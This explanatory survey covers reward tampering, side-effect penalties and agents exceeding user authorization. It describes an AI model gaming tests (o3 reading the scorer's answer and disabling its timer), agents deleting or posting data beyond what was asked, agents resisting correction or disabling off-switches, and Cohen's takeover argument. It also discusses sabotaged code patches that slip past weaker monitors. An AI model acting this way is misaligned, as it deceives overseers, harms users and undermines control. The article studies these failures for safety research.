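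One remedy, proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber, is for the agent to judge its plans by its current reward function, rather than by the rewards it would receive after changing the function. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes a similar argument. An agent that wants high output from a reward-issuing box has a reason to hack the box. But if the agent uses the box to score the predicted outcomes of its plans, the box also scores the plan to hack it, and there is no reason to expect that plan to score highly.

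In the grid, what the agent gathers depends on what it assumes about its later actions. If it expects a corrected function to change them, it avoids the user to protect the faulty function, which is one way to resist correction, and it gathers rocks. If it plans as though its current function will govern all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user or change the function, and it gathers diamonds once the user has corrected the function.

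Judging plans by the current reward function does not stop the cleaning robot from covering the sensor, because that function still gives the false reading a high score. Bill Hibbard proposed computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead. The robot then gets no reward for covering the sensor, because it believes that the sensor is covered and the floor is still dirty.

This works only if the reward function interprets the robot's beliefs correctly, which is difficult when they consist of numbers inside a neural network. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues also emphasise that preventing tampering does not solve the problem of specifying a good reward. A robot whose reward function ignores corners will leave them dirty even if it never tampers with that function.

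### The argument that advanced agents would seize their reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently capable agent would tamper even if its designers sent rewards only for good behaviour. Such an agent has to learn from experience what produces reward. The cleaning robot might hypothesise that it is rewarded for a clean floor, or that it is rewarded for a sensor reading that shows a clean floor. Both hypotheses predict the same rewards as long as the sensor works and nothing covers it.

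The argument has six premises:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent generates hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do, so it will think of both explanations.
2. An advanced agent that plans under uncertainty probably understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts accordingly.
3. It probably has no strong built-in bias towards the explanation its designers want.
4. An experiment that separates the explanations costs little, whichever is true.
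5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably do it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable opponent in any game that it is possible to win.

The first four premises lead the agent to experiment. Suppose the robot gives the reading hypothesis a probability of only 0.1 and expects to do N more runs. Covering the sensor once costs it 8 if the floor hypothesis is true. If the reading hypothesis is true, it can earn 10 instead of 8 on every run. The expected gain from the experiment is

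0.1 × 2N − 0.9 × 8 = 0.2N − 7.2,

which is positive when N is more than 36. Over 1,000 runs the robot expects to gain about 193. With a probability of 0.01, the experiment still pays if N is more than 396.

If the experiment fails because somebody notices the covered sensor and withholds the reward, the robot can reject the idea that the sensor reading is what counts, but not the idea that the reward signal itself is. Every reward it has received was a reward signal, so no observation can refute the second idea. More generally, Cohen and colleagues say that the agent can never separate the message from what the message refers to.

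Under the last two premises, tampering leads to catastrophe. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter explain that an agent that controls its reward would want to secure that control permanently. People might try to take back control, and the agent could always use more energy to make its control slightly more secure, so it would compete with people for resources they need to survive.

Some premises are less certain than others. In the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen estimates how likely they are to fail, deliberately biasing his estimates towards optimism. He gives a 40% chance that the second premise fails for at least 40% of the very advanced agents that incautious developers run, and a 30% chance that the fourth fails for at least 30% of them. He still puts the probability that advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe at 39% or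 more.

The calculation shows that the fourth premise depends on the agent's horizon. An agent that cares only about its next 20 runs would not cover the sensor, which is why Cohen and colleagues discuss short-sightedness as a possible safeguard. According to *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), a pessimistic agent, which judges each action by the worst of its plausible hypotheses, would not run the experiment either.

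### Does reward become the goal?

The argument assumes that an agent trained with rewards tries to obtain reward. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, disputes this. According to *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, his objection is that reward shapes a trained system's behaviour but "is not the optimization target".

The objection starts from how training works. In a basic method of reinforcement learning, after an action *a* with reward R, the training program changes the network's parameters θ by an amount proportional to

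R · ∇ log π(*a* | *h*),

where ∇ log π(*a* | *h*) is the direction in which the parameters must move to make that action more probable after the history *h*. The reward determines how strongly the program reinforces what the agent just did. Nothing in the formula requires the network to represent reward or to want it. If the cleaning robot never covers its sensor during training, the program never reinforces covering, however much reward it would have brought. The robot might end up wanting clean floors, or wanting to vacuum carpets.

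Supporters of this view also point out that people can learn from pleasure without devoting their lives to maximising it. Cohen replies that this is weak evidence about reinforcement learning, because people have many instincts that they did not learn from reward.

Cohen's main reply concerns tasks that an agent has to figure out as it goes. Suppose a developer keeps giving an agent unfamiliar video games and lets it play each one 50 times. To do well, the agent must form ideas about what produces points, test them, and do whatever works. Cohen argues that this amounts to deliberately optimising reward. An agent that has learned this strategy for games would at least consider it elsewhere and discover that it works there too.

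The reply shows that a capable agent can work out what brings reward, but it is less convincing about what the agent wants. A person may know that a drug would feel wonderful and still refuse it. Similarly, the video-game player might pursue points because it wants to win the game, and have no interest in points it could get by editing the score. Cohen would answer that only an agent that considers both ways of getting points can do well in every kind of environment. But developers train agents in a limited range of environments, and tampering may increase reward in few or none of them.

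*The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* mostly agrees with Cohen, but lists three ways in which a trained system might stop pursuing reward. The rewards may stop when developers deploy it. It may think about its own situation and stop caring about reward. Or it may always have wanted something else, which coincided with reward in training but no longer does once circumstances change. The essay doubts the last two possibilities, because a system that generalises well enough to be dangerous should also generalise well in pursuing reward. That argument has a gap, because an agent that loses a skill fails at its tasks, which lets training correct it, whereas an agent whose goal has drifted may go on completing its tasks for a long time.

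If Cohen is right, advanced agents will tend to tamper with their rewards. Turner's view makes tampering less likely, but it also implies that developers cannot choose an agent's goal just by choosing its reward. The remedies differ too, since protecting the reward signal does not help with an agent that pursues something other than reward.

### Reward hacking in a current setting

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how often a language-model agent cheats. OpenAI's model o3 cheated to raise its score in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, and in 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) at a broader set of software tasks. METR suggests that the rate was higher on RE-Bench because o3 could see the whole scoring function in those tasks.

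In one task, o3 had to write a faster version of a program. It instead submitted code that searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer, which the scorer had already calculated, and returned it. The code also disabled a step that the timer relied on. By the definitions above, taking the answer exploits a badly specified test, and interfering with the timer is tampering.

These results do not settle the dispute between Cohen and Turner. An agent whose goal is a high score would behave this way, but so would one whose training had reinforced a habit of making tests pass by any available means. The results do show that existing systems tamper, not only hypothetical superintelligent ones. o3 is now an old model, so the rates may not hold for its successors.

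### What instructions leave unstated

Someone who gives an agent a task in ordinary language describes the result they want, without writing a reward function, and relies on the agent to work out the limits on what it may do. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Emily, who asks an agent to look through her inbox and suggest which messages she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list, but it also archives several threads and deletes some promotional emails. She loses nothing important, but the agent has done more than she asked.

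Conventional software uses access controls, which either allow an operation or block it. These controls cannot express all of Emily's request. The agent needs to read her mail to make suggestions, and she might later want it to delete messages. Whether a deletion is acceptable depends on what she has asked for, which the mail server does not record.

Emily could never finish listing everything she does not want. Ten optional extra actions, each either acceptable or not, allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different sets of limits, and a one-sentence request fits many of them. A human assistant narrows these down using custom, knowledge of the employer and a sense of which actions need a quick question first. Emily may not have decided on some of the limits until somebody asks.

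Longer instructions help only with problems the writer foresees, as the PocketOS agent's narrow rule about git commands showed. Instructions to avoid all unnecessary changes raise the separate problem of how to measure unrequested change.

### AuthorizationBench

Zhang and colleagues built AuthorizationBench, published in October 2026, to measure how often agents exceed what a user has authorised. Each task has an authorization contract (*I*, *C*, *O*), where *I* is the user's instruction, *C* lists criteria for completing the task, and *O* lists actions outside the authorization. Of these, the agent sees only the instruction.

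In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. The agent finds the correct fix, and also posts sensitive code to the forum from the user's account. This run meets a completion criterion in *C* but also matches a forbidden action in *O*. A benchmark that scored only completion would count it as a success.

The team expanded 44 real cases of agents taking unauthorised actions into 286 tasks, in settings ranging from office work to healthcare. The simulated workplace did not block unauthorised actions, but every task could be completed without them. Four models attempted every task once at each combination of two reasoning effort levels and three agent programs, which gives 286 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 6,864 trajectories (complete records of a run).

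Agents acted outside their authorization in 19.2% of trajectories. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of model, effort and program. It was almost the same, 19.1%, among trajectories in which the agent completed the task. All the tasks derive from known failures, so the overall rate is not an estimate for everyday work. The benchmark could also undercount violations, because it includes only those listed in *O*.

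Agents overstepped at almost the same rate with low reasoning effort (19.3%) as with high effort (19.1%). One explanation is that more reasoning helps an agent find a way to finish the task but cannot supply a limit that the user never stated. Attacks were not the main cause either, since in matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6% when the environment contained malicious instructions.

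Agents that consulted the user before completing the task overstepped in 14.0% of trajectories, compared with 21.6% for the rest. After Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, agent program, reasoning effort and type of task, the odds of overstepping were still about 40% lower for agents that asked. This is an association, since nobody randomly assigned agents to ask. Agents may ask more often when a boundary is easy to notice, and they might have respected those boundaries anyway. The simulated user also answered every question and refused every improper proposal, while a real user may be away or may approve requests without reading them.

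### The Authorization Drift Benchmark

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, November 2026) presents a second benchmark, which gives agents more reason to overstep. The paper defines a boundary with four parts: the data an agent may access, the tools it may use, the scope of its task, and how long it may continue. Drift occurs when an agent crosses any of these limits while pursuing the user's goal, without being prompted by an attacker. For instance, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email already has the contact details it needs, but it searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

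Each of the 648 tasks offers an unauthorised shortcut and a permitted route that takes some effort. Cao and colleagues ran 13 models and collected 25,207 trajectories. The most capable models, which completed at least 90% of their tasks, drifted in 43% to 61% of runs. Collecting too much data was the most common violation for nearly every model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the task in 92% of runs, but completed it without drifting in only 40% of runs.

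Agents did not generally have to overstep to complete the tasks. For 86.18% of the tasks analysed, at least one run across eight models succeeded without any violation. But in a human check of 20 tasks, the permitted route was judged feasible in only 70% of them.

These rates are much higher than AuthorizationBench's, largely because Cao and colleagues kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs took one of the planned shortcuts. They describe their benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of how often agents drift in ordinary use.

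An agent can have a low drift rate because it does little, which gives it few chances to overstep. Llama 4 Maverick drifted in only 3% of runs, but it completed just 27% of its tasks. Model size alone does not explain the differences in drift, since the largest Qwen model drifted less than several smaller ones.

Cao and colleagues also tried an agent program that plans the whole task before carrying it out. With one Qwen model, this cut drift from 61% of runs to 8%. But the model completed far fewer tasks, and the share of runs that both succeeded and stayed within bounds fell from 37% to about 21%.

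## Side effects that nobody asked for

An agent can complete the right task and still cause side effects, which are changes to its environment that the task did not call for. In the standard example, a robot must carry a box across a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The reward depends only on the box and the time taken, so the robot walks into the vase.

This robot's designers do want the box on the other side of the room, so its goal isn't wrong. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits an ideal reward into a task part, which scores the job, and an environment part, which specifies how to treat everything else, whatever the job is. A wrong goal, like that of the robot that vacuumed clean carpets, is an error in the task part, whereas this robot breaks the vase because its reward has no environment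 part. Better training would not save the vase, since a perfect optimiser of the stated reward would take the same path.

Side effects also differ from unauthorised actions. An agent that reads a private mailbox without permission may change nothing.

### The frame problem

Designers can add a penalty for breaking vases and, after the next accident, another for scratching the floor. Such penalties, like longer instructions, help only with problems that designers foresee or have already seen. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) relates this to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969 for AI systems that reason in logic. Such a system needs a description of what each action changes and what it leaves alone. Otherwise it cannot infer that a lamp is still lit after the robot has moved a box. With 20 actions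 and 100 facts about a room, there are 2,000 combinations to cover, and in nearly all of them the action leaves the fact unchanged.

A designer who wants to prevent side effects could need a long list of things that should stay unchanged. The alternative is to penalise change in general. This might work because people have already arranged most environments to suit themselves, so a large change is more likely to hurt than to help. Lindner and colleagues credit this argument to Rohin Shah and others.

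### A penalty for change

Most proposals have the form

R(*s*) = R_task(*s*) − λ · *d*(*s*, *s*′).

Here *s* is the current state and *s*′ is the baseline state the designer compares it with. The deviation *d* measures how far apart they are, and the weight λ sets how much that difference matters relative to the task.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) explains why penalizing irreversible changes is better than banning them. Breaking a vase and breaking eggs for an omelette are both irreversible, so a ban would forbid both. But a robot can avoid the vase by taking a few extra steps, while it can't make the omelette without breaking eggs. With a suitable weight, a penalty outweighs the small gain from a shortcut through the vase but not the large reward for the omelette.

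### Choosing the baseline

The simplest baseline for a side-effect penalty is the agent's starting state. This works if only the agent changes the environment. But suppose the agent is in a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent can lower its penalty by taking the dish off the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

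The inaction baseline is the state that the environment would be in by now if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer eats the sushi in that case too, so the agent gains nothing by interfering. But this baseline causes trouble when the task is to prevent something. Suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for taking it off. The intact vase then differs from the baseline, in which it is broken. If the penalty for that difference is 0.1 per step, keeping the vase safe for 20 steps gives 1 − 2 = −1. Putting it back so that it breaks three steps later gives 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The agent's best plan is therefore to rescue the vase, collect the reward and put the vase back to break, which is called offsetting.

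*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent offsetting. This baseline compares the agent's latest action with doing nothing at that one step, starting from the agent's current state. The agent is penalised once for lifting the vase. After that, the intact vase is part of the baseline, so putting it back does not reduce the penalty.

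This baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing at that step. The usual remedy is a rollout, which uses a world model to simulate two futures, one where the agent acts and then does nothing, and one where it does nothing at all. The penalty then depends on the difference between these futures, which makes it sensitive to the model's accuracy.

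Rollouts still fail in some cases. In an example from the 2020 paper, an agent goes shopping, and wind through the open front door will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The rollout penalises the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door. The penalty applies whether or not the agent closes the door afterwards, so it saves time by leaving the door open. If the deviation measure also counts changes for the better, closing the door adds a further penalty, because it alters what would happen by default. The ordinary inaction baseline handles this case correctly, since the vase would be intact if the agent had never left the house.

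The agent should close the door it opened, but it should not undo its rescue of the vase. Lindner and colleagues distinguish means from results. Opening the door was only a means of getting to the shop, while keeping the vase intact was the point of the task. None of the baselines makes this distinction. Krakovna and colleagues proposed keeping the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for as long as its task stays completed. Lindner and colleagues object that many tasks have no final state to reward, that a large enough reward could make the agent ignore later harm, and that an agent that keeps receiving reward has a reason to avoid shutdown. They suggest using a causal diagram to identify the consequences of reaching the goal, and discouraging the agent from undoing those consequences but no others. They leave open how to do this for tasks without a clear goal state.

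### Measuring the deviation

Two common measures use reachability. Let N be the number of steps that a policy takes to get from state *x* to state *y*. The reachability of *y* from *x* is

ρ(*x*, *y*) = max over policies of E[γᴺ].

With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90, and a state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. The three main deviation measures are:

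- Unreachability: 1 − ρ(*s*, *s*′), or how hard it is to get back to the baseline.
- Relative reachability: the average over all states *x* of max(ρ(*s*′, *x*) − ρ(*s*, *x*), 0), or how much harder it has become to reach states in general.
- Attainable utility: the average over a set of auxiliary rewards *i* of |Vᵢ(*s*′) − Vᵢ(*s*)|, where Vᵢ is the most reward of kind *i* that the agent could still earn.

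Suppose a room holds three vases, each intact or broken, and ignore everything else. There are 2³ = 8 states, and all of them are reachable while every vase is intact. Breaking one vase leaves four reachable states, breaking two leaves two, and breaking all three leaves one. For attainable utility, take one auxiliary goal per vase, worth 1 if that vase is intact. With γ = 1, the deviations are:

| Vases broken | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
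|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |

The unreachability penalty reaches its maximum when the agent breaks the first vase, so it doesn't discourage the agent from breaking the others. Krakovna and colleagues designed relative reachability to fix this. Its penalty does keep rising, but in this example each vase adds only half as much as the one before, and in a room with ten vases the tenth would add about 0.001. Weighting some states more than others, which they suggest as future work, could help. The attainable utility penalty rises by the same amount for each vase here, but only because the auxiliary goals count vases.

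### Working the attainable-utility penalty

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, write the reward with this penalty as

R(*s*, *a*) − (λ/*n*) Σᵢ |Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) − Qᵢ(*s*, ∅)|.

Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the value, under auxiliary reward *i*, of taking action *a* and then doing as well as possible. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing, and *n* is the number of auxiliary rewards.

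Suppose a shortcut through the vase earns a reward of 1. If the agent does nothing, its two auxiliary values are 0.8 and 0.5. The shortcut lowers the first to 0 and leaves the second unchanged, so the average change is (0.8 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.4. With a penalty weight of λ, the shortcut scores 1 − 0.4λ. A detour earns 0.9 and changes neither value, so the agent takes it when 0.9 > 1 − 0.4λ, or λ > 0.25.

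Whether the agent breaks the vase depends heavily on the auxiliary goals. If the designer had picked only the second goal, the shortcut would carry no penalty and the agent would break the vase however large λ was. Adding eight goals unrelated to the vase would cut the average change to 0.08, and λ would then have to exceed 1.25 to protect the vase.

The method assumes that an agent's ability to pursue one goal tends to rise and fall with its ability to pursue others. Broken factory equipment, for example, makes it harder to produce many kinds of product. If most goals are linked like this, an agent that preserves its ability to pursue a few arbitrary goals will usually preserve its ability to pursue the one people wanted. Designers can then correct a mistaken reward later, because the agent has not destroyed what it needs to pursue the corrected one.

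### The gridworld experiments

Researchers first tested these penalties in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. The 2018 paper compared the three baselines and three measures using simple agents that learned over 10,000 episodes. One world contained the sushi belt and another the vase on a belt. In a third, a box blocked the way to the goal. The agent could push the box into a corner, where it would stay permanently, or take a slightly longer route and push it to one side. Either move made the starting state unreachable, because the agent ended up on the far side of the box.

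With the starting-state baseline, the agent took the customer's sushi under both relative reachability and attainable utility. With the inaction baseline, it put the rescued vase back on the belt under most versions of the penalty. With unreachability, it pushed the box into the corner whichever baseline was used. The agent avoided all three failures when relative reachability or attainable utility was combined with the stepwise baseline.

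The tuning makes these results look better than a designer could expect in practice, because it relied on a score that a designer who has not foreseen the side effect would not have. For each penalty and world, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure that included the side effect.

Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds and drew the auxiliary rewards at random. Their full method, with the stepwise baseline and nine-step rollouts, passed every test, while each simpler variant failed at least one. The starting-state version blocked a pallet on its way to a person, and the inaction version put the vase back. A version that penalised only losses of value disabled an off-switch, because it ignored the increase in what the agent could achieve by staying on. A version without rollouts also disabled the switch, because the shutdown came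 one step too late for the penalty to count it fully. Five random auxiliary rewards were enough to produce careful behaviour, which supports the hypothesis that goals are linked, at least in worlds with a few dozen states.

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) gave these penalties a firmer justification by arguing that side effects matter because people may later want something else done in the same place. Their agent earns extra reward for remaining able to complete a randomly drawn future task, but only if that task would also have been possible had the agent done nothing. In deterministic worlds, this reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability, and they proved that it gives the agent no incentive to interfere.

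One test of the future-task method used a puzzle in which the agent collects coins and can get boxes stuck against walls. Collecting a coin is irreversible, so an agent rewarded only for keeping the starting state reachable lost that reward whether or not it got boxes stuck. It caused as many side effects as an agent with no safeguard: two per episode in the puzzle with two boxes and three in the puzzle with three. The future-task agent caused none with two boxes, but the exact calculation ran out of memory with three. A neural-network approximation worked with both sizes and caused 0.53 and 1.04 side effects per episode, respectively.

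### SafeLife

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli moved to SafeLife, a game with billions of states. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules, so one disturbance can spread. The agent earns reward for tasks such as creating grey cells in marked areas. A separate score, hidden from the agent, measures how much the agent disturbs existing green patterns.

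Random rewards over so many states would have been too hard to learn, so the team trained a small network to compress what the agent sees into a single number and used that number as the only auxiliary reward. They compared the result with the same learning method without a penalty. The penalty cut side effects to 28% of this baseline on the best of four tasks and to three quarters of it on the worst. On the task where new cells appeared at random, side effects fell to 39% and the agent earned 11% more reward. On one other task, the penalty lowered the reward.

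Using four or eight auxiliary rewards gave worse results than using one, although using more had helped in the gridworlds. This surprised Turner and colleagues, who could not fully explain it. The experiments showed that a penalty can work with an auxiliary goal not designed for the task, but they did not establish a rule for choosing one. Raising the penalty's weight made the agent more cautious, and at the highest settings the agent stopped moving altogether.

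### What the agent cannot see

All these penalties compare states, but an agent on the internet sees very little of the state that its actions affect. Osogami (2025) argues in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* that this limits impact measures to relatively simple environments such as gridworlds, and notes that researchers have done little work on partly observable states. Turner and colleagues listed this case as untested in 2020.

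Suppose that deleting a storage volume lowers the average auxiliary value by 0.4 if somebody is using the volume and by nothing otherwise. An agent that is 95% sure that nobody uses it expects a change of 0.02. If deleting it earns 0.1 more than a careful alternative, λ has to exceed 5 before the agent chooses the alternative. If the agent knew that the volume was in use, λ would only have to exceed 0.25. A penalty can't make up for a false belief about what is being destroyed, and the PocketOS deletion may have involved such a belief. The penalty could still give an agent a reason to check first.

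Osogami proposes regulating agents by how many actions they take in a row without human involvement, because an agent's actions are always observable even when their effects are not. If experience shows that sequences of a given length carry very little risk, regulators could allow slightly longer ones. The proposal assumes that developers can identify and exclude actions that are harmful on their own. That assumption is weak for agents with broad access, since a single request once deleted a company's database.

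### When doing nothing is no guide

Penalties that use inaction as a baseline depend on inaction being harmless, but a car on a motorway would crash if the agent driving it did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues point out that on a winding road, the stepwise baseline does not penalise the agent for spilling coffee in the car, because doing nothing at any moment would wreck the car anyway. Continuing to follow the road would be a better baseline, but somebody has to define the equivalent for every task.

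Lindner and colleagues add that many real environments are chaotic. If an agent's movements eventually alter the weather, every action leads to a future that differs greatly from the baseline. A high penalty weight then stops the agent from acting, while a low one permits real damage as well as harmless differences. They favour Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein's idea of comparing the *probabilities* of outcomes with and without the agent's actions. If the weather is equally unpredictable either way, the agent has had little effect on it by this measure. Lindner and colleagues knew of no working version in 2021.

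The size of a change is also a poor guide to whether it is bad. In one example, an agent runs a chemical plant and is penalised for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. The same kind of penalty would discourage an agent from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so for free.

Tasks that require a large change create a further difficulty. Suppose a robot has to demolish a shed, and even a careful demolition changes the average auxiliary value by 0.6. The careful demolition earns a reward of 0.9. A careless one earns 1 but also breaks the neighbour's fence, which raises the change to 0.65. The careful option beats the careless one only if λ is above 0.1 ÷ 0.05 = 2, but it beats doing nothing only if λ is below 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, so no value of λ makes the robot choose it. Using a careful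 demolition as the baseline would solve the problem, but then the designer must already know how to describe one.

Even when a good weight exists, finding it can be risky. The usual advice is to start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range can be so narrow that a single reduction skips it and turns an idle agent into a harmful one.

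Language models may avoid part of this problem because they have learned something about which changes people object to. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests this with an agent that must spend fuel to avoid killing animals its task never mentions. Every model tested drove over wild animals more often than farm animals. The models therefore avoid some unmentioned harms less reliably than others, and a developer who relies on this behaviour needs to know where it fails.

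Another option is to penalise harm directly. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents ask one another for favours, some of which can damage an absent team's work. A penalty for harming that team cut the share of these risky favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also became less helpful, granting 70.5% of favours instead of 77.5%. Such a penalty does not discourage harmless changes, but it only covers harms that somebody has defined.

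### Adjusting the weight during use

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation to language-model agents. They replace the value functions, which nobody can calculate for a real software project, with scores from any source. An overseer *qᵢ* can be a smaller model that rates a proposed action for safety. The penalty for action *a* is

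Δ(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |*qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *qᵢ*(*s*, *a*₀)|,

where *a*₀ is a cautious default, such as deferring to a person. The agent takes the action with the highest U(*s*, *a*) − λΔ(*s*, *a*), where U is its own estimate of how useful the action is.

The method also replaces the fixed weight with one that responds to results. The user sets a target α for the long-run rate of bad outcomes. After each step, the method observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

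λ ← λ + η(ℓ − α).

With a step size η of 0.3 and a target of 0.05, a bad outcome raises the weight by 0.285 and a safe one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen safe steps therefore cancel one bad one, which matches the target of one bad outcome in 20 steps.

Let λ̄ be the weight above which the agent always chooses the default. The default is safe by assumption, so the weight can only fall once it is above λ̄, and it never exceeds λ̄ + η. A weight that cannot keep rising means that losses cannot stay above the target for long. After T steps from a starting weight λ₀, the average loss is at most

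α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) ÷ T.

If λ̄ is 3 and λ₀ is 0, the bound for a target of 0.05 is 0.087 after 300 steps and 0.054 after 3,000. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. A delay of up to D steps in learning the loss adds at most D/T to the bound, where T is the number of steps.

The guarantee holds only if, for every action other than the default, at least one overseer scores it differently from the default. If all the overseers give a sabotaged program the same score as a safe one, its penalty is zero, and no weight on the penalty will prevent it. If the scores differ only slightly, the guarantee still holds, but the agent may have to become so cautious that it does little useful work.

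Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software issues from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each issue, with different amounts of effort. On average, half of the most thorough patches were written under a secret instruction to insert a security flaw. The least thorough patch was the default. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated each patch after seeing it alongside four random files from the project.

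| Rule for choosing a patch | Sabotaged patches accepted | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method tracks its targets well, but few software companies would accept the trade-off at the 5% target. Compared with always choosing the default, the method solved seven more issues and let in 15 sabotaged patches. The update rule also lowers the weight after every safe step, so the agent takes more risks during a long safe period until something goes wrong.

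The trade-off was better in a text adventure game. With a target of 15%, the method cut ethical violations from 21.5% of steps to 12.7% without losing reward. In a second game, with a target of 10%, it cut them from 30.0% to 8.2% and kept 76% of the reward.

Overman and Bayati also compared their method with a fixed weight in a gridworld where animals were plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. When both methods harmed animals on about 23% of steps, the adjustable weight earned a total reward of 70, compared with 62 for the fixed weight. In a sample winter run, the adjustable agent explored nearly twice as many squares as the fixed-weight agent and did almost three times as much harm, because it accepted more risk in winter.

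The method needs feedback after each step on whether something bad happened. In the software test, it was immediately told whether the chosen patch contained a planted flaw. A real company might not find out until months after the damage that should have raised the weight, or might never find out. Overman and Bayati acknowledge this, and say that a method for controlling long-run rates is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

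### Teaching agents what their tools do

The methods above work out an action's effects from a model of the world or from overseers' opinions. For software tools there is a simpler method, which is for the tools' makers to declare the effects. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a simulated office in which every tool has one of four effects. A *pure* tool only calculates, and a *read* tool only retrieves information. A *write* tool makes a change that somebody can correct later. A *destructive* tool makes a change that nobody can undo, such as deleting data, paying money or sending an email that people will read.

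These labels turn careful behaviour into rules that a program can check. The agent must get the user's confirmation before a destructive action, read something before changing it, and not repeat an action that has a further effect each time, such as sending an email. A task also fails if anything outside its goal has changed. This check tests directly for side effects. It is possible because the simulation contains a complete list of what exists, and the frame problem returns when the agent works in an environment without such a list.

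Kovalenko and Redchych trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on correct examples from the office. Its success rate on similar tasks rose from 53% to 99%. The untrained model carried out 94 destructive actions without confirmation in 498 tasks, and training removed nearly all of them. In an online shop with tools new to the model, success rose from 74% to 83%.

But in the shop, unconfirmed destructive actions rose from 7 to 24 in 547 tasks. The untrained model usually asked before spending money, and training seems to have replaced that general habit with one tied to the names of the office tools. The model had not been able to see the labels, so the researchers added them to the tool descriptions and varied the tools' names, but the number fell only to 19. A version trained to decline requests that its tools could not serve took 64 such actions. A version trained on pairs of good and bad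 actions took only five, but its success rate in the shop fell to 67%.

A developer who looked only at the office results would have concluded that training had made the agent safe. A check outside the model is less vulnerable to this kind of failure because it applies the same rule to new and familiar tools, as long as they are labelled correctly.

### Labels and undo plans

The labels supplied with tools are often wrong or too vague. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 tools into five classes by how reversible their effects are. Their class disagreed with the supplied label for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. The classes are drafts, and an AI-assisted reviewer's ratings matched them in only 75 of 148 cases. Even so, a guard that used the classes stopped the relevant action for approval in all 29 recorded runs where an attack had succeeded and could be traced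 to an action. A rule that only distinguished reading from writing did so in 18. The guard required nine extra approvals across 1,209 harmless runs.

Waghmare and Sufi's experiments with files and databases showed that whether an action can be reversed also depends on whether somebody saved the earlier state and on what has changed since. In *CoAgent* (2026), each tool saves whatever it would need to reverse its action before acting, and comes with a script that restores the earlier state. Before deleting a database, for example, the tool copies the contents, because nothing can reconstruct them afterwards.

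*POLAR* (2026) scores actions by how well a later action could reverse or compensate for them. An exact reversal gets full credit, a refund that loses a fee gets less, and an effect that has reached the outside world gets none. Like *POLAR*, *CoAgent* puts sending an email and making a payment in this last group. It delays such actions until no other agent's unfinished work could require it to undo them, because restoring a saved copy cannot retract a message that somebody has read.

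## Irreversible mistakes and the cost of exploring

Delaying emails and payments works because the tools' makers already know that these actions are irreversible. An agent in an unfamiliar environment may not know which of its actions are irreversible, and trying them is a dangerous way to find out. A trap is a situation from which no later action can recover the lost value. For example, an agent that has broken the machine with one button is in a trap.

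### Two mirror-image worlds

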